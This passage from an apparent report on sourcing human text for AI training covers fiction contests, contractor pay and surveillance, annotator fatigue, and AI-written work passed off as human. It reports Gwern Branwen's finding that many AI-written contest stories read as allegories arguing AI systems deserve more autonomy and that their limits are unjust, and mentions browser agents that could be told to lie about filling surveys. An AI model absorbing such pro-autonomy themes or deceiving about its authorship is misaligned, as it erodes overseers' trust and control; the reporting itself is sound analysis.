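Contreras Malagón also found signs that people were gaming the system, or at least that it would be easy to game. The second-highest entry on the leaderboard, with a score of 48.78, was 251 words long and kept repeating words such as "compassion" and "suffering". By his account, it contained no concrete image or real dilemma. The topic check rejected his first prompt until he added vocabulary that it seemed to require. Another user submitted the same paragraph at least nine times under nonsense titles, and the website accepted and displayed every copy.

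Repeated entries can be profitable because the software varies the style each time. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of nine attempts will be about 9 points above average and the best of 100 about 15. At 30 seconds each, 100 attempts take 50 minutes. Almost anyone could therefore climb the leaderboard by pressing a button repeatedly, whatever their writing ability, while the organisers paid for the computing.

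The organisers said the score was meant to supplement human judgement, as a low-effort approximation to reading every piece. This is a reasonable use of a rough score if people still choose the winners, but the judges may never see a good story that scores 20. The organisers could have estimated how many good stories they were missing by giving judges a random mix of high- and low-scoring entries with the scores hidden.

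The organisers chose six winners. One of them published a story in which an inspector visits a goat farm run by an AI. The AI has cut its herd from a permitted 340 to 112 because it couldn't be confident that the goats in a larger herd would live good lives. It also keeps a log of its doubts, including whether it should be making these decisions at all. The story is full of concrete detail, so at least one prize went to something very different from the keyword text. The winner disclosed that Claude wrote almost all of the story, with targeted prompting.

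The organisers released the six stories under terms that let anyone reuse them freely. They also refer to a larger dataset of submissions but don't give the number of entries, so readers can't calculate the contest's acceptance rate or its cost per piece.

*Hyperstition for Animals*, which ran that same spring on a similar theme, instead banned AI-generated and AI-assisted writing. Literary prize organizers have found such bans hard to enforce.

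### Unslop

Silverbook's company, Hyperstition AI, then ran Unslop, a contest for AI-written fiction that people might enjoy. The name comes from "slop", a common term for poor AI-generated content. Entrants had to submit a story of 500 to 10,000 words on any subject, with no human prose and no editing, along with their full set of prompts and software.

Applicants first explained what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. The first cut eliminated 100 people, according to the acceptance message that Horst reproduces, and a second eliminated more. The organisers bought the remaining entrants a subscription to a leading model and gave them until 30 April 2026 to produce a story. The format resembles the two-round contest suggested earlier for long work. The *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory* lists 18 stories by 13 authors, including six finalists.

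Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and one of the judges, thought the best entries were worth the time he spent reading them and might be worth rereading after careful editing. The blog post *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* was similarly lukewarm but noted that ChatGPT rated the work very highly. Many readers complained about the metaphors. One reader on the forum The Motte quoted three consecutive metaphors for the taste of nothing.

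Branwen was most struck that a large share of the stories could be read as allegories about AI, even when they seemed to be about something else. These stories typically dwelt on how powerless AI systems are and why people should give them more autonomy. Most of the judges, who had not been looking for this, missed it while reading the semifinalists. Branwen suggests that small biases in a chatbot's personality accumulate over a long text and lead different plots to the same few themes.

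His main example was *The Tallyman*, about a supernatural debt collector that cannot break its rules. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, one reader found no allegory in the story and suspected that the obsession was Branwen's. Another agreed that the collector stood for an AI but couldn't find the moral. Branwen replied that the collector seems to feel regret but cannot show mercy, which makes its rules look like the problem.

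Readers easily find allegories when they look for them, so this is more a hypothesis than a measurement. A fairer test would mix these stories with human-written ones on similar themes and ask readers who don't know who wrote which to look for the same message. If they found it just as often in the human stories, the message would be no reason to suspect the models.

If Branwen is right, the problem is more serious for training text than for a fiction prize. A reviewer could approve a story because its AI behaves well and miss the suggestion that the limits on the AI are unjust. The story's sympathy towards a trapped mind might even raise its compassion score. Close reading is also impractical at the scale of Silverbook's first project. If the 5,000 novels each ran to 100,000 words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need nearly 17 years.

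### What the person contributes

When a competition awards its prize for a prompt, the entrant may contribute anything from one sentence to weeks of work. D. Bohdan, an Unslop finalist, built a system that turns a few dozen words of input into a story in stages, with no further human involvement. He told Hacker News readers that his work was "the harness and the prompting", and he doesn't claim to have written the story.

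Another finalist, writing on The Motte, described making dozens of rounds of adjustments and reading hundreds of thousands of tokens of AI prose. The finalist credited the result mainly to giving the model a large collection of their own writing to imitate. The human contribution therefore included a style built up over years, which a new prompt can't replace. The finalist received $500, which just about covered the effort.

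*Notes on building a fiction machine* describes how Horst built seven AI agents with separate jobs, such as interviewing the characters or checking that physical details made sense. The system wrote empty prose when her instructions were vague. After she praised a line in which pigeons "were happening to each other", it began writing that way all the time, much as logo designers resubmitted a design after a five-star rating. She thought two of the six stories from complete runs were good, and entered her favourite.

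That choice was part of her contribution, and it affects the price. One of her runs cost $30. If they all did, each good story would cost $90 in computing, or 1.8 cents a word for a 5,000-word story. This is closer to the 3.3 cents a word that MIRI paid its human writers than to the few dollars Silverbook spent on a whole book.

Unslop's rules gave its organisers the prompts and software behind a story, which are more useful to a dataset buyer than the story alone. They could run a good system again on new subjects, though someone would still need to read each new story. A prompt typed in 30 seconds contributes mainly an idea. Hyperstition for Good's organisers wanted prompts from real people because they expected these to make the stories more varied. They could test this by having a model write the same number of prompts, generating stories from both sets and comparing the variety. If the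 two sets of stories were equally varied, the prize money would have been better spent on paying people to read the stories.

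## Expert contractors and crowdworkers at work: pay, contracts and fatigue

Most of the writing that AI developers buy comes from independent contractors who work for data companies. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), Mercor is valued at $10 billion and pays about 30,000 people by the hour, from lawyers to cooks, while its rival Surge AI is valued at $25 billion. Scale AI has more than 900,000 freelancers on its Outlier platform.

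### Recruitment and review

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target", 2026). One was Katya, the writer whose first Mercor project ended within days. The feature by 科技迷M appears to draw on the same interviews, so the two aren't independent evidence.

An AI system called Melvin interviewed Katya about her résumé, which is normal at Mercor. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advertisement for people to write research questions and answers at $50 to $60 an hour, describes a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer followed by a short paid assessment. The job takes 10 to 20 hours a week, and Mercor can end it early. The company can sign up far more people than it needs because AI interviews and contractors without work cost it very little. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three.

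Several people handle each piece of text. One worker writes a rubric, a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Others grade the rubric, use it to grade a model's answers, or write the ideal answer. Some must also explain every step they took to reach that answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. A writer can make up this reasoning afterwards, as in MIRI's project.

Developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their models fail. One linguist used to submit three or four such rubrics a week, but by late 2025 the models had improved and he was lucky to manage one. A bounty for each accepted rubric would have cut his income by at least two thirds. He was paid by the hour instead, so the buyer bore that loss until it ended the project.

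Workers seldom know which developer will use their text, and their contracts forbid them to describe the work in detail. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy helps AI laboratories keep pay low, because workers can't point to their experience when they bargain. The secrecy also prevents workers from building a reputation, which in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory makes it safer to give freelancers strong incentives.

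### Advertised rates

The median advertised rate across 3,262 listings in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. The site's rate card for 4 December shows how much pay varies by platform within each field.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
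| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of the gap reflects geography, since the table covers roles in any country. AITraining.jobs calculates that for roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform still advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in a typical kind of work. The category closest to alignment data is red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and AI safety. Its median for US residents was $90, and platforms ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery.

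Individual listings go much higher. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports that listings in October 2026 offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter specialists and $120 for software engineers. These are maximum rates for particular openings, and they don't show how many hours anyone gets.

A rough calculation suggests that many people get few hours of work. In January 2026 Mercor claimed on its website that it paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total (Fortune, 2026). That is $14 million a week, or about $467 for each of the 30,000 people who, by Mercor's count, work on its platform each week. At the average rate, they would earn that in between five and six hours. The company's figures are rounded, and some people earn far more than $467 a week, like the playwright Dzieza met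 who was making $10,000 a month, but for every such person several others must have earned very little.

A 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. That is less than a third of the median rate in the December 2026 listings. The comparison is loose because a union probably reaches more routine raters than specialists, and the listings are meant to attract specialists.

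### From the advertised rate to realised pay

A worker's realised rate is the advertised rate multiplied by the share of working time that the company pays for. Suppose a contract at $50 an hour begins with 40 hours of unpaid training. Someone who then gets 200 paid hours earns about $42 an hour, but someone whose project stops after 20 paid hours earns less than $17. Workers on Outlier reported 40 hours of unpaid onboarding, according to Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter repeating another outlet's investigation. This is weak evidence of what is typical, but even a few unpaid hours noticeably lower the realised rate on a short project.

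Workers also aren't paid for the time they spend waiting for tasks. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour in advance, and everyone rushed to complete as many as possible before the tasks ran out. She began leaving dinner whenever her phone went off.

Some of these interruptions result from how developers use the data. A developer that finds its model weak at chemistry orders a batch of chemistry text. The data company pauses the project while the developer trains on the batch and checks the results. The developer may then order something harder, so each task takes longer than the data company allowed for in its price, and the company responds by cutting pay or the time per task. Pausing makes sense for a buyer who can't judge the text without a training run, but the workers lose income while they wait.

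Pay can also fall while the work stays the same. In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a Meta project with thousands of workers, and offered them a similar one called Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21 (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). The offer promised steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. A worker would need 31 per cent more hours to earn the same. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, but a supervisor wrote that workers there who were already on the project could continue.

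A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. On Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, workers may get no notice and log in one day to find no tasks. When a company dismisses someone without giving a reason, the remaining workers can't learn from it which mistakes to avoid.

### Time limits and care

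Chris, who used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, worked for Mercor, which tracked his time to the second with software called Insightful. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Chris noticed that people who admitted to exceeding the target time for a task were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching the software off while he read instructions, and when he reached the target he kept working unpaid.

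An hourly contract with a strict target time works much like a piece rate. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. At an assumed $50 an hour, her pay per task would fall from $400 to $250 and then to $175. If careful work still takes eight hours and she does the last four and a half off the clock, she would earn about $22 an hour.

Her other choice is to hurry, which saves time worth $225 at the same rate. If getting caught would cost her only the $175 fee, she would still gain by hurrying even if the buyer caught every rushed task. If she would also lose future work worth $2,000, the buyer would need to catch only about one rushed task in ten to make hurrying a losing choice. Frequent pauses raise the share the buyer would need to catch.

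The threat of dismissal can even lower the quality of the work. The company knows exactly how long a task took but has only a reviewer's opinion of how carefully the worker did it. A worker who expects to be fired for slowness will cut corners where reviewers are unlikely to notice.

Unpaid training gives workers a reason to keep their current project, because anyone who loses a project must train for another one without pay. This should make workers more careful if they believe that careful people keep their jobs. If projects end at random, unpaid training only makes the work less attractive to people with better options, who may be the writers the buyer most wants.

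These are predictions, supported by interviews in which workers describe rushing. Nobody appears to have compared the quality of text from the same project before and after a company shortened its target time. But the retail expert responded to the last cut by asking chatbots for help, which her contract almost certainly forbade.

### Disputes over control

Close monitoring creates a legal problem for companies that call their workers independent contractors. Under California's ABC test, a company must prove that a worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent business doing the same kind of work. If the company can't prove all three, the worker counts as an employee and is entitled to the minimum wage, overtime and breaks.

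Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he said the company had recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, which represents employees in such cases, adds that he accused Scale of docking pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true. A court has given preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

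Mercor faces a similar case in Texas, brought on behalf of more than 30,000 workers (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June 2026 the company asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

Other disputes concern the data that companies collect about workers. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor after a data breach. Lawyers at Hausfeld allege in one complaint that Mercor held recorded AI interviews, facial data and screenshots taken by Insightful, according to their page *Mercor Data Breach*.

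In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), noyb said that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A Paris research group found that someone could use the records to reconstruct a video of the whole session. Scale rejected the accusations, saying it discloses its practices and workers agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

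If courts treat these workers as employees, data companies will have to pay for more of the time workers spend training and waiting for tasks. Human text would cost more, but companies would also have a reason to hire fewer people and keep them longer, which would give each worker more to lose by being careless.

### Two safety datasets and their terms

Researchers who collect their own data can set gentler terms, partly because they need much less from each person. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for PRISM, a 2024 dataset of opinions about chatbots. Participants answered a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with models, rated the replies from 1 to 100 and explained their views in writing. About 1,400 people completed the conversation stage, producing 8,011 conversations with 21 models. PRISM was unusual in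 linking each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, which let researchers study how people disagreed instead of averaging their ratings.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge what an AI assistant should share on a user's behalf. In one example, a healthcare administrator asks the assistant to email a school about a boy's eyesight. Both versions of the email also mention his mother's money troubles. Annotators marked whether each version leaked private information or left out something useful, chose the better one and explained why.

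The annotators worked through Prolific, a research platform, for £10 an hour. Each needed a degree, at least 200 previous submissions and an approval rate of 99 per cent or more. They read guidelines and did a practice example, then judged six items each. Nobody could do a second batch, so they had no future work from this buyer to lose, but a rejection could still lower their approval rate. Someone with exactly 200 submissions could have two rejected and stay at 99 per cent, but a third rejection would shut them out of studies with the same requirement.

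The order of the steps matters most. Tamber and colleagues had annotators submit labels, a preference and an explanation before seeing an AI-generated comparison of the two responses. The comparison listed what each response contained without judging whether that content belonged there. Annotators could then revise their answers if they had overlooked something. Showing the comparison first would have saved time, but annotators might have looked only for the details it mentioned. The chosen order reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because annotators could still change a sound judgement after reading the comparison. A buyer who keeps both versions of the answers can measure how often this happens.

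Explanations had to contain at least 12 words, and the website displayed a warning if someone tried to save an item in under 90 seconds. These rules are easy to satisfy with padding, so a model also scored every explanation for specific detail and checked whether it matched the annotator's choice and the text. Researchers reviewed people whose explanations were often flagged and deleted all the work of those they judged careless. In the writing trial by Nangia and colleagues, where nobody checked the explanations, about half of the sample were copies or near-copies.

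The final dataset contains 3,516 annotations by 599 people on 1,350 pairs of responses. Annotators agreed on which response was better 78 per cent of the time. That is well above chance, but the study had no comparison group without the audit or the delayed AI analysis, so we can't tell how much either one helped. The small batches required hundreds of people, each of whom had to learn the task before judging six items. Long dialogues take much more training, so buying them this way would be expensive.

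### Telling fatigue apart from other changes

Fatigue is a decline in performance that is caused by earlier work and can be reversed by rest. Boredom can begin with the first task, and a change of subject may cure it without any rest. People also get faster and more accurate as they practice a task, which can cancel out the effect of fatigue. If three hours of practice add five points to a writer's score and fatigue takes away five, the score stays level, although the writer would do better after a rest.

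Dropout can hide a decline even more completely. Suppose 100 annotators start a long session. Half are right 90 per cent of the time and half 70 per cent, so the average is 80. Over five hours everyone's accuracy falls by five points, and 40 of the weaker annotators leave. The remaining 50 strong annotators score 85 and the ten weak ones 65, so the average the buyer sees rises to nearly 82 even though every annotator has got worse.

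To detect fatigue, a buyer has to compare each person's late work with their early work. The buyer also has to randomize the order of the items, since the later ones may otherwise be harder. Even then, the people who stay to the end may be those who tire least. The buyer could pay a random group extra to finish, which would keep more of the people who tire faster in the comparison.

### Long careers and long sessions

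The largest study of long-term crowdwork, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2017), found that the quality of individual workers' output stayed very stable over time. Kenji Hata and colleagues analysed nine million annotations by Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom had repeated the same kind of task for weeks or months. They could predict the quality of a worker's output from the worker's first five tasks.

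They also varied the quality standard for accepting work. Workers didn't adjust to it; those above the standard carried on as before, and many of those below it left. This fits badly with the economic theory that workers decide how careful to be by weighing effort against the risk of rejection. If the result also holds for longer writing, a buyer would gain more from a good entry test than from a carefully set penalty.

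There are good reasons to doubt that it holds for everyone. Mechanical Turk workers could stop whenever they liked, so many probably quit for the day before their work suffered. Their tasks were also short and dealt with images. Some of the workers Dzieza interviewed had much less control over their hours. One described spending several 16-hour days inventing documents for an imaginary company, and others swapped tips on staying awake because they didn't know when the next tasks would arrive.

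Performance often declines within a single session. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Checking AI drafts that are almost always right is a similar task, because the reviewer must stay alert for rare errors.

In 2009, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak studied a task closer to writing, which was answering a web survey. They randomised the order of the questions and told people the survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. When a question came later, people answered it faster and wrote less. Their answers to rows of similar questions also became more uniform. Because the order was random, the change can't be due to later questions being harder, though it could be due to boredom. Fewer people started or finished the longer versions, so dropout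 may have hidden part of the decline.

Breaks help, but probably not by much. Hans Henrik Sievertsen and colleagues examined about two million school tests in Denmark for a 2016 paper. Scores fell by 0.9 per cent of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day and rose by 1.7 per cent of a standard deviation after a break of 20 to 30 minutes. In 2022, Patricia Albulescu and colleagues reviewed experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes and found that they made people feel less tired and more energetic but did not clearly improve overall performance. In 2015, Peng Dai and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers brief diversions such as comics. The workers stayed longer, which is useful to a buyer who has paid to train them, and the quality of their work was about the same.

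There are no comparable studies of preference or safety annotation, even from 2025 and 2026. The six-item batches in *PrivacyAlign* probably prevented most fatigue, so the study can't show how annotators perform in their third hour of work. A tired annotator might start always choosing the longer answer, which would teach a model to be wordy even though the labels wouldn't look random.

A buyer could test for fatigue by repeating comparisons at random points in a session, as in the consistency check described earlier. Reliably detecting a fall in consistency from 95 to 86 per cent would take at least 160 repeated comparisons from each part of the session, pooled across annotators. The buyer should also check whether annotators' preference for longer answers grows over time, which a consistency check would not detect.

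### Distress from harmful text

People who write or label safety data often read descriptions of violence and abuse. The distress this causes can last long after a shift ends, so it requires different safeguards than fatigue does. It may also affect their judgement by making them avoid the material or become less sensitive to it.

The best-known case involves Sama, a data company that hired workers in Kenya to label harmful text for OpenAI. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a price of $12.50 an hour. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, including some that described child sexual abuse. All four employees he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama said the workload was 70 passages a shift and workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour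 after tax. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down and selling its assets in November 2026, and that it cited lawsuits as a cause.

Similar complaints have arisen in the United States. King & Siegel report that Outlier workers sued Scale AI over assignments to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse, saying the company gave them too little psychological protection. According to a suit against Mercor, a man accepted a project without knowing he would have to record sexually explicit scripts, and he risked losing access to the platform if he stopped.

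Even ordinary chatbot conversations can upset the people who rate them. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account, describes having to score an assistant's replies from 1 to 5 and justify each score. Some users had asked whether they were lovable, and the writer wondered whether they knew that a stranger would read their questions.

Workers don't always find such tasks distressing. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from language models, and reported that participants generally enjoyed the work and felt motivated by the goal of making AI safer. But these people had chosen to continue after warnings about the content, and anyone the task upset was more likely to leave before describing the experience. Dropout can therefore make a task look harmless, just as it can make tired annotators look accurate.

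A contract can let workers skip any text without losing pay or future projects. The buyer could then record how often workers skip and ask those who leave why they left. If workers lose money by skipping, the buyer can learn little from a low skip rate about how the work affects them.

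## AI-written text submitted as human work

In the $20,000 commission described earlier, a writer earns $5,000 for a 25,000-word set that takes 125 hours, or $40 an hour. If she has a chatbot write it and spends ten hours tidying the result, she earns $500 an hour unless a reviewer notices.

Submitting AI-written text is much harder to deter than ordinary carelessness because it saves a writer nearly all of the effort instead of part of it. At $40 an hour, the 115 hours she saves are worth $4,600. If she risks only the $5,000 fee, the buyer must catch 92 per cent of such sets before honest work pays better. If she would also lose future work worth $20,000, catching about 18 per cent is enough. Hourly pay doesn't remove the temptation, because she can still bill for all 125 hours.

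Even if the text is good, four writers who use the same chatbot supply something closer to the work of one, and the buyer hired four people partly to get independent sources. The loss is worse with judgements, because an annotator who asks a model which of two answers is better passes on the model's preference, including the mistakes the buyer hoped a person would catch. Two annotators who ask the same model will agree nearly every time, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement could reward them more than it rewards careful ones. The buyer also doesn't know that there is an AI draft, unlike in incentive collapse, where the buyer supplies it.

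### The first measurements, in 2023

The 46 per cent figure that press reports quote for AI use on Mechanical Turk comes from a small experiment. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 people.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector. The training data were human summaries from before ChatGPT existed and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The new detector was right on 99 per cent of the examples held back from training. It then estimated the probability that each of the 46 new summaries was AI-written. The probability was above 50 per cent for 21 summaries (46 per cent of the total) and above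 98 per cent for 15 (33 per cent).

Keystroke records supported the result. The detector classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. This is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged 45 per cent of human work would still pass all five about one time in 20. The sample was also small, so the true share could lie anywhere from 20 to 61 per cent. Summarising an abstract is also an unusually easy job to hand to a chatbot.

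In a follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether buyers could discourage the practice. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the same task. They asked some people to use their own words and directly asked others not to use AI. They showed some the abstract as an image, so that it couldn't be copied, and disabled copying and pasting for others.

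| Estimated share using AI | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking people not to use a model, combined with an obstacle such as disabled pasting, cut the estimated rate of model use by over 40 per cent. Asking people to use their own words made no clear difference. However, a buyer who disables pasting also loses one of the best signs that someone used a model.

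The AI summaries were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the essential keywords, 40 per cent compared with 31 per cent. A reviewer who scored each summary separately would therefore have preferred the AI text and missed the loss of variety. Of 31 workers whose timing or pasted text showed they had used AI, only 11 admitted it, although the researchers had promised to pay them anyway.

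### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

These rates describe people using the chatbots of 2023, which couldn't read a screenshot as easily as today's can. The best recent comparison of platforms is *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), based on a five-minute survey about drones run in the summer of 2025. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if a participant both copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted to using AI.

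This flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Participants on both platforms had approval rates above 98 per cent, so a high approval rate is evidently a poor guide to who writes the answers. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some accounts belonged to the same people. Mechanical Turk has since closed, so the Prolific figure is more useful now, but it represents only four of 50 people.

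The lower figure of 8 per cent doesn't show that AI use on Prolific fell after 2023. Writing an opinion about drones takes less effort than writing a medical summary, and a rule based on pasting misses people a text classifier would catch. In a 2025 study by another team, 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. They were describing a habit rather than what they did in one survey, but the result suggests that 8 per cent is low.

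Xu and Malkin also disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. The estimated rate of AI use fell to at least about 28 per cent, but 29 per cent of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The ban seems to have exposed people who had never intended to do the work. Fast completion didn't identify AI users either, since suspected users took longer than the others, if anything.

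A newer risk is the browser agent, a model that can fill in a web page by itself. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete their survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version but refused all 30 when the survey requested human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 attempts at the human-only version. When the agents finished, they nearly always answered truthfully when asked whether an AI had filled in the form. A buyer can add both the request and the question for free, though a determined worker could tell the agent to lie.

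For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed were AI-written. This is a count of researchers, so it doesn't show what share of the text was AI-written. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without labelling them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.

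There seems to be no comparable measurement for expert contractors. The case of the retail expert who turned to chatbots when her time limit shrank shows that some experts submit AI-written text, but not how often it happens. Data companies that take screenshots of their contractors' work could probably publish an estimate if they were willing.

### A prize-winning story under suspicion

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries in 2026. Readers and judges cut them to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press (2026). Regional winners receive about $3,350 and the overall winner about $6,700, so the prize money averages less than $3 per entry. That is a very poor return on a month of writing but a decent one on five minutes with a chatbot, if the chatbot's story is as likely to win as any other entry.

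The literary magazine Granta published the winning stories in May. On 18 May the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that the Caribbean winner, *The Serpent in the Grove* by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, looked AI-generated. Another user ran it through a detector made by Pangram, which classed it as entirely AI-written. Pangram, which sells the detector, describes this in *AI is writing prize winning fiction*. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone later ran every winning story since 2012 through the detector without the writers' permission, and that it flagged Nazir's story and two others as at least partly AI-written. A Pangram researcher told Scroll.in that no story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written.

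Nazir insisted that the story was his own. Granta had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said that the magazine had shown the story to Claude, which replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but identified a few oddly specific passages as possible signs of a human author. Rausing gave no error rate for this method and conceded that the truth might never be known.

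The organisers spent a month on their own review. They decided against using detectors, partly because writers hadn't agreed to have their unpublished work checked that way. Instead they asked all the regional winners how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the organisers were satisfied that nobody had used AI to write the winning stories. Nazir then won the overall prize. He said he had written six or seven drafts, often by dictating to his phone (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

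The review didn't settle the argument, and Granta ended its partnership with the prize. Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, had been furious that the organisers stood by Nazir, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

The same dispute arose again in October over the $13,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram flagged almost all of the winning story, by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe. He denied using AI, and the organisers cleared him after a month. In France, the Prix Goncourt dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien from its longlist after an investigation, although he too denied using AI. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the accused writers were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair called the accusations racist.

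### What a detector's error rate means

A detector can make two kinds of mistake, and an organiser needs to know the rate of each. Suppose a share *p* of the texts are AI-written, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the human ones. Then the share of flagged texts that honest people wrote is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*].

The table applies this to 7,800 entries, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI-written stories.

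| AI-written entries | Human stories wrongly flagged | AI stories flagged | Honest writers flagged | Honest share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 702 | 70 | 9% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 70 | 77 | 52% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 702 | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 0.8 | 1% |

If AI-written entries are rare, a detector that wrongly flags one human story in 100 flags more honest writers than dishonest ones. Waiting for repeated flags before acting doesn't protect an honest writer whose natural style triggers the detector, because the detector will keep flagging her work.

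The real error rate is therefore crucial, and it varies by detector. Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. NPR points out that the best-known study of this bias, from 2023, predates the release of Pangram's detector, and that most studies of Pangram have found no false accusations against non-native writers. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, still warns against relying on detectors alone.

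*The Atlantic* defended its article by saying that Pangram had classed all 25 previous Caine winners as human. This is useful evidence, but 25 stories are too few to establish a very low error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 11 per cent of human stories would still clear all 25 about one time in 20. Pangram also cleared about 65 Commonwealth winners from 2012 to 2024, at five a year, which makes an error rate above 4.5 per cent unlikely. It then flagged three of the next ten. If the error rate were 1 per cent and mistakes were independent, that many would be wrongly flagged less than once in 8,000 attempts.

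Chance is therefore a poor explanation for all three results, but any errors may not be independent. Older stories had been online for years, so Pangram may have trained its detector on some of them as examples of human prose. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people increasingly use words that chatbots favour, which could make recent human writing more likely to be flagged. The calculation also can't show which of the three results is right, or whether a flagged author used a model for a whole draft or for a few sentences. A reader had already suspected Nazir's story, but this adds little support because the reader and the detector may have reacted to the same phrases.

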